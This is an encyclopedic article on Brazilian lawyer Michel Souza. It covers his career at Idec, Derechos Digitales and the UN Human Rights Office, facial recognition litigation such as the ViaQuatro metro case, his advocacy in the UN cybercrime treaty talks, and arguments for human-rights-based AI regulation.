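# Michel Souza: Brazilian lawyer, digital rights advocate and UN human rights officer

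## Legal training and career, from Maringá to the UN Human Rights Office

Michel Souza, in full Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza, is a Brazilian lawyer who works on digital technology and human rights. He is a Human Rights Officer at the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR). *Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza* (2026), a short profile from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, lists him in the office's Digital Tech and Human Rights Section. He was previously director of public policy at Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that defends human rights in digital environments across Latin America. Before that, he was a lawyer at Idec, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Defense.

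The order of those three jobs is clear, but his published biographies give almost no years for his posts or degrees. The only way to date a job is by the hearings, interviews and talks at which he appeared for an employer.

### Education

Souza earned his first degree, in law, at the State University of Maringá, in the southern state of Paraná. He also has a master's degree and a doctorate in law from the University of São Paulo, and an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in comparative law and economics from the International University College of Turin. A footnote in *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil* (Souza and Zanatta, 2021) lists all four degrees, with the LL.M. between the master's and the doctorate, which is probably the order in which he studied. His co-author, Rafael Zanatta, has the same degrees from the same universities, except for the doctorate,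 and at the time directed the Data Privacy Brasil Research Association.

Of Souza's degrees, only the doctorate has a firm year (2018) or a known subject. In the thesis, *Audiência pública no judiciário brasileiro* ("Public hearing in the Brazilian judiciary"), Souza (2018) studied how courts hear outsiders when one ruling will settle a very large number of cases. Rodolfo de Camargo Mancuso supervised it.

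In Brazil, a disputed bank charge or pension rule can produce thousands of nearly identical lawsuits, and two procedures let a court answer the common question once. In a repetitive special appeal, the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for federal law outside constitutional matters, decides a few representative appeals, and its ruling then applies to the rest. A second procedure, known as the IRDR, works the same way in the state courts of justice and the federal regional courts. Both save a great deal of time, but the problem is that most of the people whose cases depend on the ruling took no part in the case that produced it.

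A public hearing is one possible remedy. Souza hypothesized that hearings could give interested people and outside experts an equal chance to take part and influence the judges. He examined hearings that courts had held in repetitive cases, using a qualitative comparison of several cases. He found that hearings can broaden what a court considers, but that the recent ones had not reached their potential and courts still had problems to solve in how they set them up and ran them. He added that any assessment must take into account Brazil's inequalities and the peculiarities of its state and justice system.

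The thesis's stated questions and findings do not involve technology. At this stage Souza specialized in civil procedure and access to justice, and he later came to digital work through consumer law.

### Idec

The 2021 article gives Souza's occupation as lawyer at Idec. Idec's *Os direitos dos consumidores na Internet e os impactos do PL 84/99* (2011), a presentation to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies about an internet bill, describes the institute as an independent defender of consumer rights founded in 1987. It also helps explain why a consumer body works on internet law. Idec treats consumption as an exercise of citizenship, so it considers choosing a product or signing up for a service a political act as well as a private one. Because of that view, it has continued to work on issues involving technology companies. Idec's *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento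 de inteligência artificial* (2024), for example, is a letter to the data protection and competition authorities about Meta's use of consumers' data to train AI.

The best evidence of Souza's work there is a set of slides for another hearing in the Chamber of Deputies, on 27 May 2021. Idec's *Facebook e WhatsApp compartilhamento de dados sem base legal* (2021) names no speaker, but the only contact on its last slide is an Idec e-mail address in Souza's name. The address indicates that he was on the staff at that date and was probably the presenter.

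The hearing concerned new terms of use for WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014 for US$22 billion. WhatsApp had changed its privacy policy in 2016 to combine its data with Facebook's, and Idec had responded with a report on "forced consent" and complaints to the national consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a further change, which users had to accept by February, a deadline later extended to 15 May.

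Idec argued that the sharing had no legal basis under the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. A company needs such a basis for each use it makes of personal data, and the slides go through the candidates:

- Consent failed because the offer was all or nothing. Users could not accept one use of their data and refuse another, so their agreement was not free.
- Necessity failed because a messaging service can carry messages without passing data to Facebook.
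- Legitimate interest, which can allow a company to process data without consent, failed because the purposes were vague and broke with what consumers could reasonably expect.

Idec also made a competition argument. WhatsApp had about 120 million active users in Brazil, and some mobile plans let customers use it without limit. Quitting would have meant losing that way of reaching everyone else who used it. Idec argued that a company in that position abuses its economic power when it tells users to accept the terms or leave. The institute also objected to the lack of special treatment for children and adolescents.

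Four Brazilian authorities had by then issued recommendations to the companies, and Idec thought the resulting 90-day agreement insufficient. It wanted WhatsApp to stop sharing the data and sending the notices that had led users to accept.

These were the institute's positions, and the slide deck doesn't show how much of the reasoning was Souza's own. After leaving Idec, he approached facial recognition in the same way, testing a business practice against consumer law and data protection law together.

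### Derechos Digitales

He must have changed jobs between the end of May and November 2021, within six months of that hearing. *We Need Greater Transparency and Debate on the Use of Surveillance Technology* (2021), a Sur Journal interview from that November, introduces him as director of public policy at Derechos Digitales.

His new employer was a regional organisation with a wider agenda than Idec's. *Latin America in a Glimpse* (Venturini, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an independent non-profit founded in 2005. Much of its early work was on open access to culture and knowledge. It helped translate and adapt for Chile the Creative Commons licences, which let authors permit others to reuse their work. Its co-executive directors, Jamila Venturini and J. Carlos Lara, told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network to which it belongs, that the agenda had since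 changed because a handful of companies had come to dominate the popular services and governments had begun to use the technology for questionable purposes.

The organisation works through research, public information and advocacy, with staff from more than ten countries. Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America* lists four people with public policy in their titles: a director, two coordinators and an analyst. The present public policy director, Paloma Lara-Castro, a lawyer from Paraguay, follows the UN and inter-American human rights systems, analyses regional and global public policy, and does research and advocacy on gender and technology. The organisation and APC have jointly submitted reports on Chile, Brazil and Ecuador to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records. They also worked together on proposals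 for the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation.

For Derechos Digitales, Souza is known to have spoken on UN negotiations in March 2022, lectured at the São Paulo Public Defender's Office in February 2023, and made a statement about rules for AI in May 2023.

Much of Souza's daily work seems to have been finding out what governments were buying. In the 2021 interview, he told Sur Journal that research with Al Sur, a consortium of eleven Latin American organisations, had identified around 40 facial recognition initiatives in the region. Four or five were in Brazil, where he knew there were many more. He said public authorities could not answer campaigners' questions. They expected the technology to reduce crime but did not know how it would do so. It was also hard to find out which companies were lobbying, especially for local projects such as cameras in schools.

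He described himself there as "a lawyer working in the area of technology, human rights and litigation", and said a journalist would see the same issue differently. He wanted people working on racism, migration, children's rights and press freedom to join the debate, partly so that they could jointly bring court cases.

Souza complained that governments treat the purchase of surveillance technology as day-to-day administration, as though they had no need to listen to the public or to the people affected. In his 2018 thesis, he had asked how people could be heard before a court decided their cases along with thousands of others. The concern is similar, though the setting is different and Souza does not draw the comparison himself.

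Souza left the organisation sometime between May 2023, when he was still speaking for it, and 8 July 2025, by which time he was at OHCHR. Lara-Castro was public policy director by that same day. She may have succeeded him directly, or someone else may have held the post in between.

### The UN Human Rights Office

The July 2025 date comes from ITU's *Defending Our Voice* (2025), the programme for a panel that Derechos Digitales organised at a UN forum on the information society. Souza represented OHCHR on the panel, and Lara-Castro represented Derechos Digitales, Souza's former employer. The programme lists him as Michel Oliveira de Souza, Sur Journal as Michel Roberto de Souza, and the 2021 article as Michel R. O. Souza. All three names refer to the same man, although Souza is among the most common surnames in Brazil.

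The slides for the February 2023 lecture, *Reconhecimento facial* (Souza and Zanatta, 2023), give his full name as Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza and his organisation as Derechos Digitales. They also cite the 2021 article as "Souza & Zanatta", which connects the Derechos Digitales director to the Idec lawyer. ITU's 2026 profile gives the same full name and lists him at OHCHR. The July 2025 programme lists the same four degrees, from the same three universities, as the footnote written when he was at Idec. The matching names and degrees make it almost certain that these sources describe the same person.

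Before joining OHCHR, Souza praised one of its reports in the 2021 interview, calling it "very precise and important". In the report, Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on certain uses of AI until states met a series of human rights requirements. At Derechos Digitales, his job was to press governments and UN bodies from outside, whereas a Human Rights Officer is an international civil servant and speaks for the institution in that role.

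Little is public about his duties inside the Digital Tech and Human Rights Section. The one specific assignment on record is a seat on a task force about money. ITU's *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development* sets out its origin and its membership. UNGIS is the United Nations Group on the Information Society, which brings together the UN bodies that deal with digital matters, and ITU acts as its secretariat. The mandate comes from paragraph 67 of General Assembly resolution 80/173, which invited ITU to set up an internal group to do three things:

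- assess the gaps and challenges in how developing countries finance digital development;
- make concrete recommendations for strengthening those mechanisms, building on the existing practice of development banks, donors and the private sector;
- monitor the financial commitments that follow.

The group has to do this "within existing resources", so the resolution gave it no new budget, and it has no power to spend or to bind anyone. Its findings go to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which will discuss them at its thirtieth session in 2027 before member states consider them.

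The task force has 29 members from 24 organisations, including the World Bank, the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization and the UN's regional economic commissions. Souza and another Human Rights Officer, Li Zhou, hold OHCHR's two seats. About half of the members, including Zhou, list the digital economy as a field of expertise. Souza lists digital technology and human rights, and is the only member to list human rights.

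## Facial recognition in Brazilian consumer and civil law

On 14 February 2023, Souza and Rafael Zanatta, his co-author on the 2021 article, gave a presentation to the São Paulo Public Defender's Office on how civil and consumer law apply to facial recognition. The office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, was already a plaintiff in two lawsuits over cameras in the São Paulo metro. The slides carry both men's names and don't divide the material between them, so their claims are attributed here to both.

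### What counts as facial recognition

Souza and Zanatta opened with definitions of facial recognition that do not agree. The identity-checking company IDwall describes a system that measures a face (its outline, the distance between eyes and nose, any scars), turns the measurements into a mathematical pattern and compares it with images in a database to estimate the probability that two faces belong to the same person. Under that definition, a camera that only guesses a shopper's age is not doing facial recognition. The slides also include a wider definition from a bill in the city of Porto Alegre, which covers software that processes images of faces to identify people, verify who they are or sort them into categories.

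The disagreement comes from using "facial recognition" for three different operations. Detection finds that an image contains a face, which is enough to count the people who walk past a screen. Inference estimates something about a person, such as age, gender or mood, and can do so without knowing who the person is. Identification matches a face to a stored one, either by checking a patient against the photograph on file, usually called verification, or by searching a whole database.

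### The debate in civil law

The civil law theory that Souza and Zanatta presented covers more than identification, the most obvious threat to privacy. They quoted the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who argued that the information about a person forms an "electronic body" and that dignity should protect it along with the physical body. Otherwise, in his view, the person becomes a kind of open-cast mine where anyone can dig for information. They also quoted the Brazilian data protection scholar Danilo Doneda, who thought the law must sometimes act directly on processes that seem remote from the person, such as the introduction of a new technology, because they eventually affect people. On this view, a court has reason to examine a camera system before anyone can show an injury.

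Souza and Zanatta's own contribution, in the 2021 article, was to call for the debate to move from "endemic bias" to "endemic oppression". Complaints about bias concern errors, such as software misreading some groups more often than others, and a vendor can answer them by improving the software. Souza and Zanatta were concerned with what the technology allows its owner to do even when it works. They argued that it makes possible new forms of systematic violations of fundamental rights, and that this provokes new kinds of legal resistance.

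This is a strong claim, and the slides offer little argument for it. The four cases that follow don't depend on it, since each involved a more ordinary failing, such as a company not telling anyone about its cameras.

### What the rules require

The LGPD gives extra protection to "sensitive" data, which includes biometric data linked to a natural person. To process it, a company needs specific, highlighted consent or one of the exceptions in article 11. Identification clearly falls under this rule. One exception covers fraud prevention and the person's security, so a company can sometimes identify a customer without consent. In *Biometria facial, acesso à saúde e direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, a technical note from Idec, Navarrete, Contri and colleagues (2023) argue that the company must still offer another way to prove identity, because less harmful ways exist. They add that a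 company cannot rely on legitimate interest to process sensitive data.

How the LGPD applies to detection and inference is less clear. A company can argue that the data are not linked to anyone because it does not know whose face it measured.

That reply is much weaker under the other two laws. The 1990 Consumer Defense Code entitles consumers to clear information about a service and to freedom of choice, and protects them from coercive or unfair commercial methods. These rights apply whether the camera counts, classifies or identifies people. Article 20 of the Civil Code lets people prohibit the use of their image, and claim compensation, if the use harms their reputation or has a commercial purpose. It makes exceptions for uses that are authorised or needed for justice or public order. The article does not require the user of the image to know the person's name.

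Consent is therefore the main way for a business to use faces lawfully. Souza and Zanatta write that the customer must agree before the camera starts to capture images, through a positive act such as scanning a QR code at the shop entrance. A customer who refuses must still get the product or service. Navarrete and colleagues give the same conditions in nearly the same words, drawing on a guide that Idec wrote with the research centre InternetLab.

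One of the federal bills on the slides would have required much less of shops that identify their customers. They would only have had to put a sign or sticker at the entrance, which informs people without seeking their consent. Another bill would have required a prior impact report showing that no form of identification without biometrics would be sufficient.

Souza and Zanatta also presented stricter guidelines, issued in 2021 by the committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Under these guidelines, private companies should not use facial recognition in open places such as shopping centres, especially for marketing or private security. The guidelines would also prohibit reading emotions in hiring, education or insurance. They do not bind Brazilian courts, which can be more permissive, as the ViaQuatro judgment shows.

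### Hering and ViaQuatro

Hering, a clothing chain, used facial recognition in a São Paulo shop without telling customers or asking their permission. Idec demanded an explanation in 2019, and Senacon, the national consumer secretariat, penalised the company in 2020. Souza and Zanatta reported that Senacon relied on the Consumer Defense Code, the Constitution and article 20 of the Civil Code, and found that Hering had violated its customers' personality rights, which protect a person's name, image and private life under civil law.

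ViaQuatro, which holds the concession for Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "digital interactive doors" at seven stations in 2018. These were advertising screens with cameras, and software from AdMobilize estimated how passengers reacted to the advertisements. Idec sued ViaQuatro on 30 August 2018. Instituto Alana (2019), a children's rights organisation, joined the case as an outside adviser to the court. It quotes Idec's description of the practice as automated market research that was done without the participants' permission and that the company could sell to advertisers.

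Idec asked for an end to the collection, compensation for the use of passengers' images and at least R$100 million in collective damages. Early on, the court granted an injunction giving ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. The judge later ordered the cameras covered with stickers as well.

According to IRIS's *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (2019), ViaQuatro argued that it had processed no personal data because it only detected faces, built no individual profiles, deleted each passenger's information at once, and kept only anonymous totals.

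The first part fails because ViaQuatro itself told the court that the doors measured gender, age group, emotions and attention time. This is inference, which the word "detection" obscured. The company may well have identified nobody, but that answers only the charge of identification.

IRIS, a Brazilian research institute on internet law, tested the rest of the defence by following the data through the system:

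1. The camera captures a face. A face is personal data by its nature, which is why identity documents carry photographs. The law sets no minimum duration, so capturing a face for a fraction of a second still counts as processing.
2. The software locates about 80 points on the face, converts them into numbers and estimates mood, gender and age from them. IRIS considered this mathematical model sensitive biometric data, comparable to a fingerprint.
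3. The system adds the result to a total and, according to ViaQuatro, discards the rest. Only here could the data become anonymous, and the company had not proved that they did.

Deleting the data at the third step doesn't undo the processing at the first two, so the defence fails even if ViaQuatro told the truth about storage. The second step is the most open to dispute, because a model good enough to register a smile may not be good enough to pick one passenger out of thousands. IRIS partly answered this by arguing that someone could identify the passenger by combining the measurements with the time of capture or the city's travel card database.

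Inferring people's emotions or gender from their faces can also harm them, even when they are not identified. In an expert opinion to the court, which it summarised in *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020), the digital rights organisation Access Now said that emotion detection lacks a scientific basis and that automated gender recognition harms trans and non-binary people.

According to the court's stamp on the IRIS opinion, Souza electronically signed the filing in this case on 11 July 2019. The judgment lists the opinion among Idec's submissions, so he was acting for Idec almost two years before the WhatsApp hearing. The stamp does not show whether he wrote any of Idec's arguments.

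Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição (2021) ruled largely in Idec's favour on 7 May 2021. She put the burden of proof on ViaQuatro, which had not asked for an expert examination of its own equipment. The company had offered a report from a separate lawsuit that three people had brought and lost. She refused to admit the report because Idec had no part in producing it, and noted that the expert had studied identical equipment, not the doors in the stations.

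She added that even if the company had proved that it recognised nobody, it would still have collected passengers' images for profit without their knowledge. She wrote that even mere detection "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". Her wording on the LGPD was cautious, but she also found violations of the Consumer Defense Code and of the right to one's image, for which it mattered little how the software classified a face. Although the LGPD was newer than the doors, she applied it because her orders governed future conduct.

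*São Paulo court halts metro's facial recognition*, a news item from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Souza as a lawyer in Idec's digital rights programme. He said such a system should not operate "without adequately informing passersby, without transparency, and without asking for consent."

Conceição's ruling allowed ViaQuatro to resume using the doors if it first gave passengers clear information and obtained their consent, though it is hard to see how an advertising screen on a busy platform could do that. She also distinguished the doors from security cameras, which she considered acceptable and necessary.

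The judge called R$100 million in damages "extremely excessive" and awarded R$100,000, payable to a public fund. One of her reasons was that nobody had proved that the company shared the images or stored them permanently. The storage argument had failed as a defence, where ViaQuatro had to prove it, but it helped the company when the judge set the amount. In *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*, Access Now estimated that the decision would protect 350,000 passengers, which makes the award equivalent to less than 30 centavos per passenger.

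Both sides appealed. On 10 May 2023, three months after the presentation, the São Paulo Court of Justice upheld the judgment against ViaQuatro and raised the damages to R$500,000. This is the latest known ruling, and according to Idec (2023), the company could still appeal.

In their closing points, Souza and Zanatta favoured precautionary remedies that end the unlawful practice, with compensation as a secondary aim. They would probably have considered the injunction more important than the award, because it stopped the collection years before the amount was settled.

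### The Metrô company and Hapvida

The Companhia do Metropolitano (Metrô), the state company that runs other lines of the same network, bought a new camera system with facial recognition. In 2022 the state and federal public defenders, Idec and two other organisations sued the company for about R$42.8 million in collective damages (Instituto Alana, 2022). According to Souza and Zanatta's summary, they complained that the company had not assessed the system's impact or considered the risks to vulnerable people.

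Judge Cynthia Thomé heard the request for an injunction in March 2022. Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) reports that the court ordered Metrô to stop using the technology and rejected the company's challenge in April. According to Souza and Zanatta, by the time of the presentation the Court of Justice had suspended the injunction and the case was heading for a technical examination.

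Hapvida, a health insurer, required patients to confirm their identity with a face scan before examinations and procedures. Some of the patients were children with autism, and the complaint was that the requirement injured their dignity. The consumer protection agency of Amazonas state ruled against Hapvida, and its counterpart in Maranhão suspended the scans for autistic people. Insurers have a real interest in preventing fraud, which makes this a harder case than an advertising screen. But an insurer could check a membership card instead, and Navarrete and colleagues recommend that health insurers not use facial biometrics on children at all.

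Souza and Zanatta concluded from the four cases that companies, as well as the state, have "positive obligations" to reduce risks to fundamental rights. In practice, most of the pressure came from consumer bodies and public defenders, one case at a time. Brasil de Fato's *Como suas fotos são armazenadas?* (2026) reports that Idec launched a new campaign for regulation of facial biometrics in June 2026.

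## Civil society's place in UN digital negotiations

The consumer bodies that challenged Hering and ViaQuatro could rely on existing laws, but at the UN Souza worked while governments were still deciding what the law would be. In March 2022 he spoke for Derechos Digitales at the first session of the Ad Hoc Committee, in which UN member states negotiated a cybercrime treaty. His statement was about procedure, specifically who could attend, who would see the drafts, and how long outsiders would have to respond.

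Many digital rights groups had not wanted the treaty, which Russia first pushed for (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). According to Fundación Karisma's *Letter to Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2022), an open letter from civil society groups, more than 40 organisations and experts urged governments to vote against the proposal, warning that it threatened human rights. The letter also cites years of reports of abuses under overbroad cybercrime laws. Once the negotiations went ahead anyway, the groups could only try to influence the text.

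### How the Ad Hoc Committee worked

The General Assembly created the committee in December 2019. In May 2021, it set the committee's procedure in *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (UN General Assembly, 2021). The committee would hold at least six sessions of ten days each, divided between New York and Vienna, and then a concluding session. States were to seek consensus, but if every effort to reach it failed, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting could decide.

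A non-governmental organisation (NGO) with consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council could register for the cybercrime treaty negotiations. Other NGOs needed a place on a list that the Chair drew up and sent to member states for objections. Under the original draft resolution, a single state could have vetoed an organisation on that list. By 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions, the General Assembly adopted a United Kingdom amendment that left the final decision to the committee as a whole, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. China and Nicaragua opposed the change, arguing that the draft already provided for NGOs. Derechos Digitales had consultative status, so it didn't need the states' approval.

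Once admitted, an NGO could attend, speak and send written submissions of up to 2,000 words, which the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the committee's secretariat, posted online. Between sessions the Chair held consultations (intersessionals), where NGOs, companies and academics could sit on panels and question governments' ideas. The road map that the committee adopted at its first session allowed only member states to negotiate and draft.

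That session ran from 28 February to 11 March 2022, and 150 states attended. The committee's report, *Informe del Comité Especial encargado de Elaborar una Convención Internacional Integral* (United Nations, 2022), lists Derechos Digitales among the 13 organisations that spoke in the general debate and the five that spoke on working methods.

### Souza's requests

Souza delivered the statement on working methods on 8 March. In *Derechos Digitales' Statement in the First session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (de Souza, 2022), he said that "meaningful participation" would allow better evaluation and let civil society contribute different perspectives. He did not define the term. It can mean at least four things:

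- being admitted, which means having a right to attend;
- being informed, which means seeing the drafts and the timetable early enough to prepare;
- being heard, which means putting a view to the people who will decide, while they can still act on it;
- changing the text, so that the treaty differs because of what an outsider said.

An organisation can have the first three and still make no difference to the treaty.

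Souza asked the committee to make revised documents available to stakeholders, the UN's word for interested parties outside government, and it largely did. States' proposals appeared on its website as they arrived, and UNODC posted revised drafts of the convention for the concluding session. Derechos Digitales' later submissions discuss the drafts article by article, so it clearly had them in time to comment.

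Souza wanted all stakeholders to be able to attend both the formal sessions and the intersessionals, and he got part of what he asked for. The intersessionals were open online as well as in Vienna, but organisations without consultative status still had to be on the approved list.

He also encouraged states to take a full part in the intersessionals, since NGOs cannot address governments that do not attend. The United Nations' *List of Participants* (2022) for the first intersessional, on 24 and 25 March, names representatives of 89 member states, compared with the 150 at the formal session. It lists Souza and Juan Carlos Lara as representatives of Derechos Digitales.

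Souza supported the Chair's plan to read the treaty one chapter at a time, and asked for enough time for each reading. The plan helped NGOs to be informed and heard, because a small organisation can prepare properly for a few announced chapters but would struggle if any article might come up on any day. The committee adopted the plan.

The first intersessional consultation was only 16 days away when Souza spoke, and he asked for more information about dates and deadlines. Without it, even an organisation entitled to attend may be unable to arrange it. Under the road map, registration was to open at least 30 days before each consultation, but the first was exempt because the General Assembly had postponed the committee's opening session. UNODC accepted offers to speak on a panel at the first consultation until three days beforehand, and the meeting was in English only.

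Souza asked how civil society could comment in writing on states' proposals, and worried that an intersessional meeting might fall only a week before the states' own deadline. But the first meeting ended two weeks before the 8 April deadline, and the second was due in mid-June, again about two weeks before a deadline.

Even with the extra week, the main problem remained that participants had to discuss topics before most of the proposed wording was due. The one advantage of the early date was that a government could still put an NGO's suggestion into its own proposal. After the deadline, NGOs had about seven weeks to read the proposals and respond in writing before the second session opened on 30 May.

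None of these requests would have guaranteed a change to the treaty, and Souza did not ask for a vote or a right to draft. It is hard to say how much he achieved, because he was backing the Chair on one point and several states on another, and dozens of governments spoke on the same agenda item before the committee approved the road map.

### What Derechos Digitales asked for in the treaty

Derechos Digitales made a submission to the second session and joint submissions with other organisations to the fourth, fifth and sixth. The submissions are in the organisations' names, so Souza's part in them is unknown.

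Derechos Digitales and APC's *Contribution to the Ad Hoc Committee*, written for the fifth session in April 2023, called above all for a gender perspective throughout the convention, starting with the preamble and Article 5. They argued that cybercrime affects people differently depending on their gender, and that governments had used cybercrime laws to silence women who spoke up. They also warned that broad powers to investigate people and share their data across borders could legitimise surveillance. They wanted a judge to authorise access to data beforehand, and a test of whether each exchange was necessary and proportionate. They also wanted a state to be able to refuse a request for help if it seriously suspected discrimination based on gender or sexual orientation. One danger was that police in a country that bans abortion or the expression of LGBTQI+ identities could use the treaty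 to obtain evidence from abroad.

For the sixth session, Derechos Digitales, R3D, IPANDETEC and Hiperderecho, all members of the Al Sur consortium, proposed amendments to the new draft. They welcomed the cut in the list of offences from 30 to 11 and the removal of offences based on what people say online. But they thought draft Article 17 could undo much of this, because it required states to punish offences from other international treaties when someone committed them using technology. An offence that negotiators had removed from the cybercrime treaty could therefore return through a treaty on terrorism, for example.

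They also wanted to replace "dishonest intent" with "malicious intent" in the hacking offences. A security researcher may break into a system without permission to expose a flaw, and a hostile prosecutor could call that dishonest.

Paloma Lara-Castro spoke for the organisation at the final round of talks on 30 July 2024. In her statement, Derechos Digitales (2024) still objected to broad provisions that could criminalise legitimate expression, and to weak human rights and data protection safeguards. She urged states to:

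- delete Article 4, the new location of the clause on offences in other treaties;
- require criminal intent for the offences in Articles 7 to 11;
- limit the treaty to specifically defined crimes that depend on computers;
- apply the safeguards to international cooperation, especially transfers of personal data;
- include gender equality throughout.

Most of these demands were at least a year old. A week later, Access Now (2024) endorsed a civil society letter complaining that proposed wording on human rights safeguards had worsened since the previous draft, and asking the Chair to include stakeholders' statements in the treaty's official negotiating record. People may consult that record later when they interpret the text.

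Derechos Digitales was thus admitted to the negotiations, informed and heard, with mixed results for the text. The shorter list of offences was a gain for its position. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* contrasts Russia's original aims, which included punishing "discrediting the authorities", with a final treaty that covers hacking and fraud. However, governments negotiated that change, and it is unclear how much outside criticism contributed to it.

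### The convention's adoption and present status

The committee approved the draft in August 2024 and the General Assembly adopted it that December. The convention opened for signature in October 2025 in Hanoi, where 72 states signed, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It will enter into force 90 days after the 40th ratification.

That is still some way off. Propp reports that by 4 December 2026 there were 96 signatories, but only three had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Brazil has signed, but the United States has not.

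Lara-Castro warned in 2024 that a further protocol could make the treaty's problems worse, and the committee now has a mandate to negotiate one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that covers extremism, offences involving historical content, and, through a catch-all, other harmful acts committed through technology. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before new offences are created.

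The role of NGOs is also unsettled again. In January 2026, states failed to agree on rules for outside participation in the Conference of the States Parties, which will oversee the convention once it is in force. They disagree about how long an observer's accreditation should last, when observers may speak and whether they may refer to particular countries. The last point matters a great deal to human rights groups because their evidence is usually about a particular government's actions.

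In a joint statement that month, published by Global Partners Digital (2026), civil society organisations described their engagement in the Ad Hoc Committee as "inclusive and transparent" and asked states to preserve it. They included groups that had criticised the content of the treaty the committee produced.

### Who should make the final decision

The states' case for keeping negotiation among governments is fairly strong. A treaty binds states, which must then change their laws and answer for how they apply them. An NGO has no such obligations, and nobody elected it to represent a country. "Stakeholders" also include businesses such as Meta and Microsoft, which both took part in the March 2022 intersessional. If every stakeholder could help draft a treaty, large companies could too, and they can afford more lawyers than Derechos Digitales.

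Some governments hold this view and also support outside participation. In a separate UN group on cybersecurity, El Salvador favoured meaningful participation with decisions left to states, and Israel suggested copying the Ad Hoc Committee's arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *Closure of the session*.

NGOs mostly accept that states make the decisions. In the same cybersecurity talks, Interface's *Position Statement* (2025), a joint stakeholder statement, conceded that states would lead the process but argued that people outside government play vital roles in cybersecurity. Negotiators who don't consult them may write rules that work badly.

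Human rights organisations also have reason to take part in the negotiations because a government is unlikely to report its own abuses. Derechos Digitales and APC cited Nicaragua's 2020 cybercrime law, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had urged the country to repeal or amend. A Nicaraguan official was one of the committee's vice-chairs. Other governments could have raised the law, but doing so might have harmed their diplomatic relations.

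This is a good argument for hearing NGOs, and it does not require giving them a vote. Its weakness is that states can listen to NGOs and then ignore them. Requiring states to explain why they reject a proposal would help, but Souza did not ask for this in 2022.

### The July 2025 panel

Souza returned to the subject in public on 8 July 2025, after he had moved to OHCHR. He spoke on a 45-minute panel that Derechos Digitales organised in Geneva at the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. The other speakers were Lara-Castro, Nandini Chami of the Indian organisation IT for Change, and Bia Barbosa of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee.

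The panel was to discuss why civil society groups from the Global South still struggle to take part in digital governance. ITU's programme listed some barriers that were familiar from 2022, such as a lack of transparency. Others, including visas, travel costs and shrinking funds, arise before an organisation reaches the meeting. Online access helps with travel, but the General Assembly's 2021 appeal for money to support participation in the cybercrime talks was for representatives of developing countries and did not mention NGOs.

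The programme also covered the growing number of forums, many of which repeat the exclusions of earlier ones. This problem is harder to fix with better procedure, because even if each new negotiation publishes its drafts and welcomes observers, an organisation with a handful of policy staff cannot follow them all. NGOs also have limited influence over the agenda, since governments have often chosen the questions by the time NGOs can comment.

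The programme does not record what Souza said. His new employer, OHCHR, had also taken part in the cybercrime negotiations. Derechos Digitales and APC cited its contribution to the fifth session when they argued for stronger privacy safeguards.

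## The case for binding human rights rules on AI

On 25 May 2023, Souza spoke for Derechos Digitales at a session on AI and other emerging technologies, part of the UN consultations on the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted the following year. He had spoken about procedure in the UN cybercrime talks, but here he set out what the organisation wanted the rules to contain.

His statement, *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive* (de Souza, 2023), is short, and its argument has four steps:

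1. Latin American governments increasingly use AI in sensitive areas of public policy, including to provide services.
2. They often do so without proper public debate or safeguards against misuse.
3. People must therefore deal with actors they know little about to obtain social security, work, health care and justice.
4. Authorities need coercive power to deal with the violations that result, so AI needs regulation based on human rights.

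The first three steps are factual claims, and Souza relied on his organisation's research for them. The fourth is more open to dispute, because someone could accept all the facts and still prefer voluntary guidelines.

One reply is that the underlying duties were never voluntary. A month earlier, OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) had pointed out that human rights standards already legally bind states. *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025) criticises the OECD's AI recommendation for leaving parts of human rights protection voluntary. But a treaty right to privacy doesn't specify what a ministry should check before it buys software, or give a regulator the power to stop the purchase. Souza wanted regulation to do both.

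### What governments were using

Derechos Digitales repeated the same claims in March 2026, in a submission to the Inter-American rapporteur for freedom of expression. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026) describes case studies of ten systems in seven countries. The organisation chose and published the studies itself, so they are not an independent check on its claims. Six of the studies date from 2021 or 2022, so they were available when Souza spoke.

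The largest case is Auxílio Emergencial, Brazil's emergency payment during the COVID-19 pandemic, which reached 67.8 million people. The state bank Caixa launched the registration app on 7 April 2020. More than 22 million people registered within 24 hours, and payments began on 9 April. Dataprev, a state technology company, selected the recipients automatically by cross-checking government databases.

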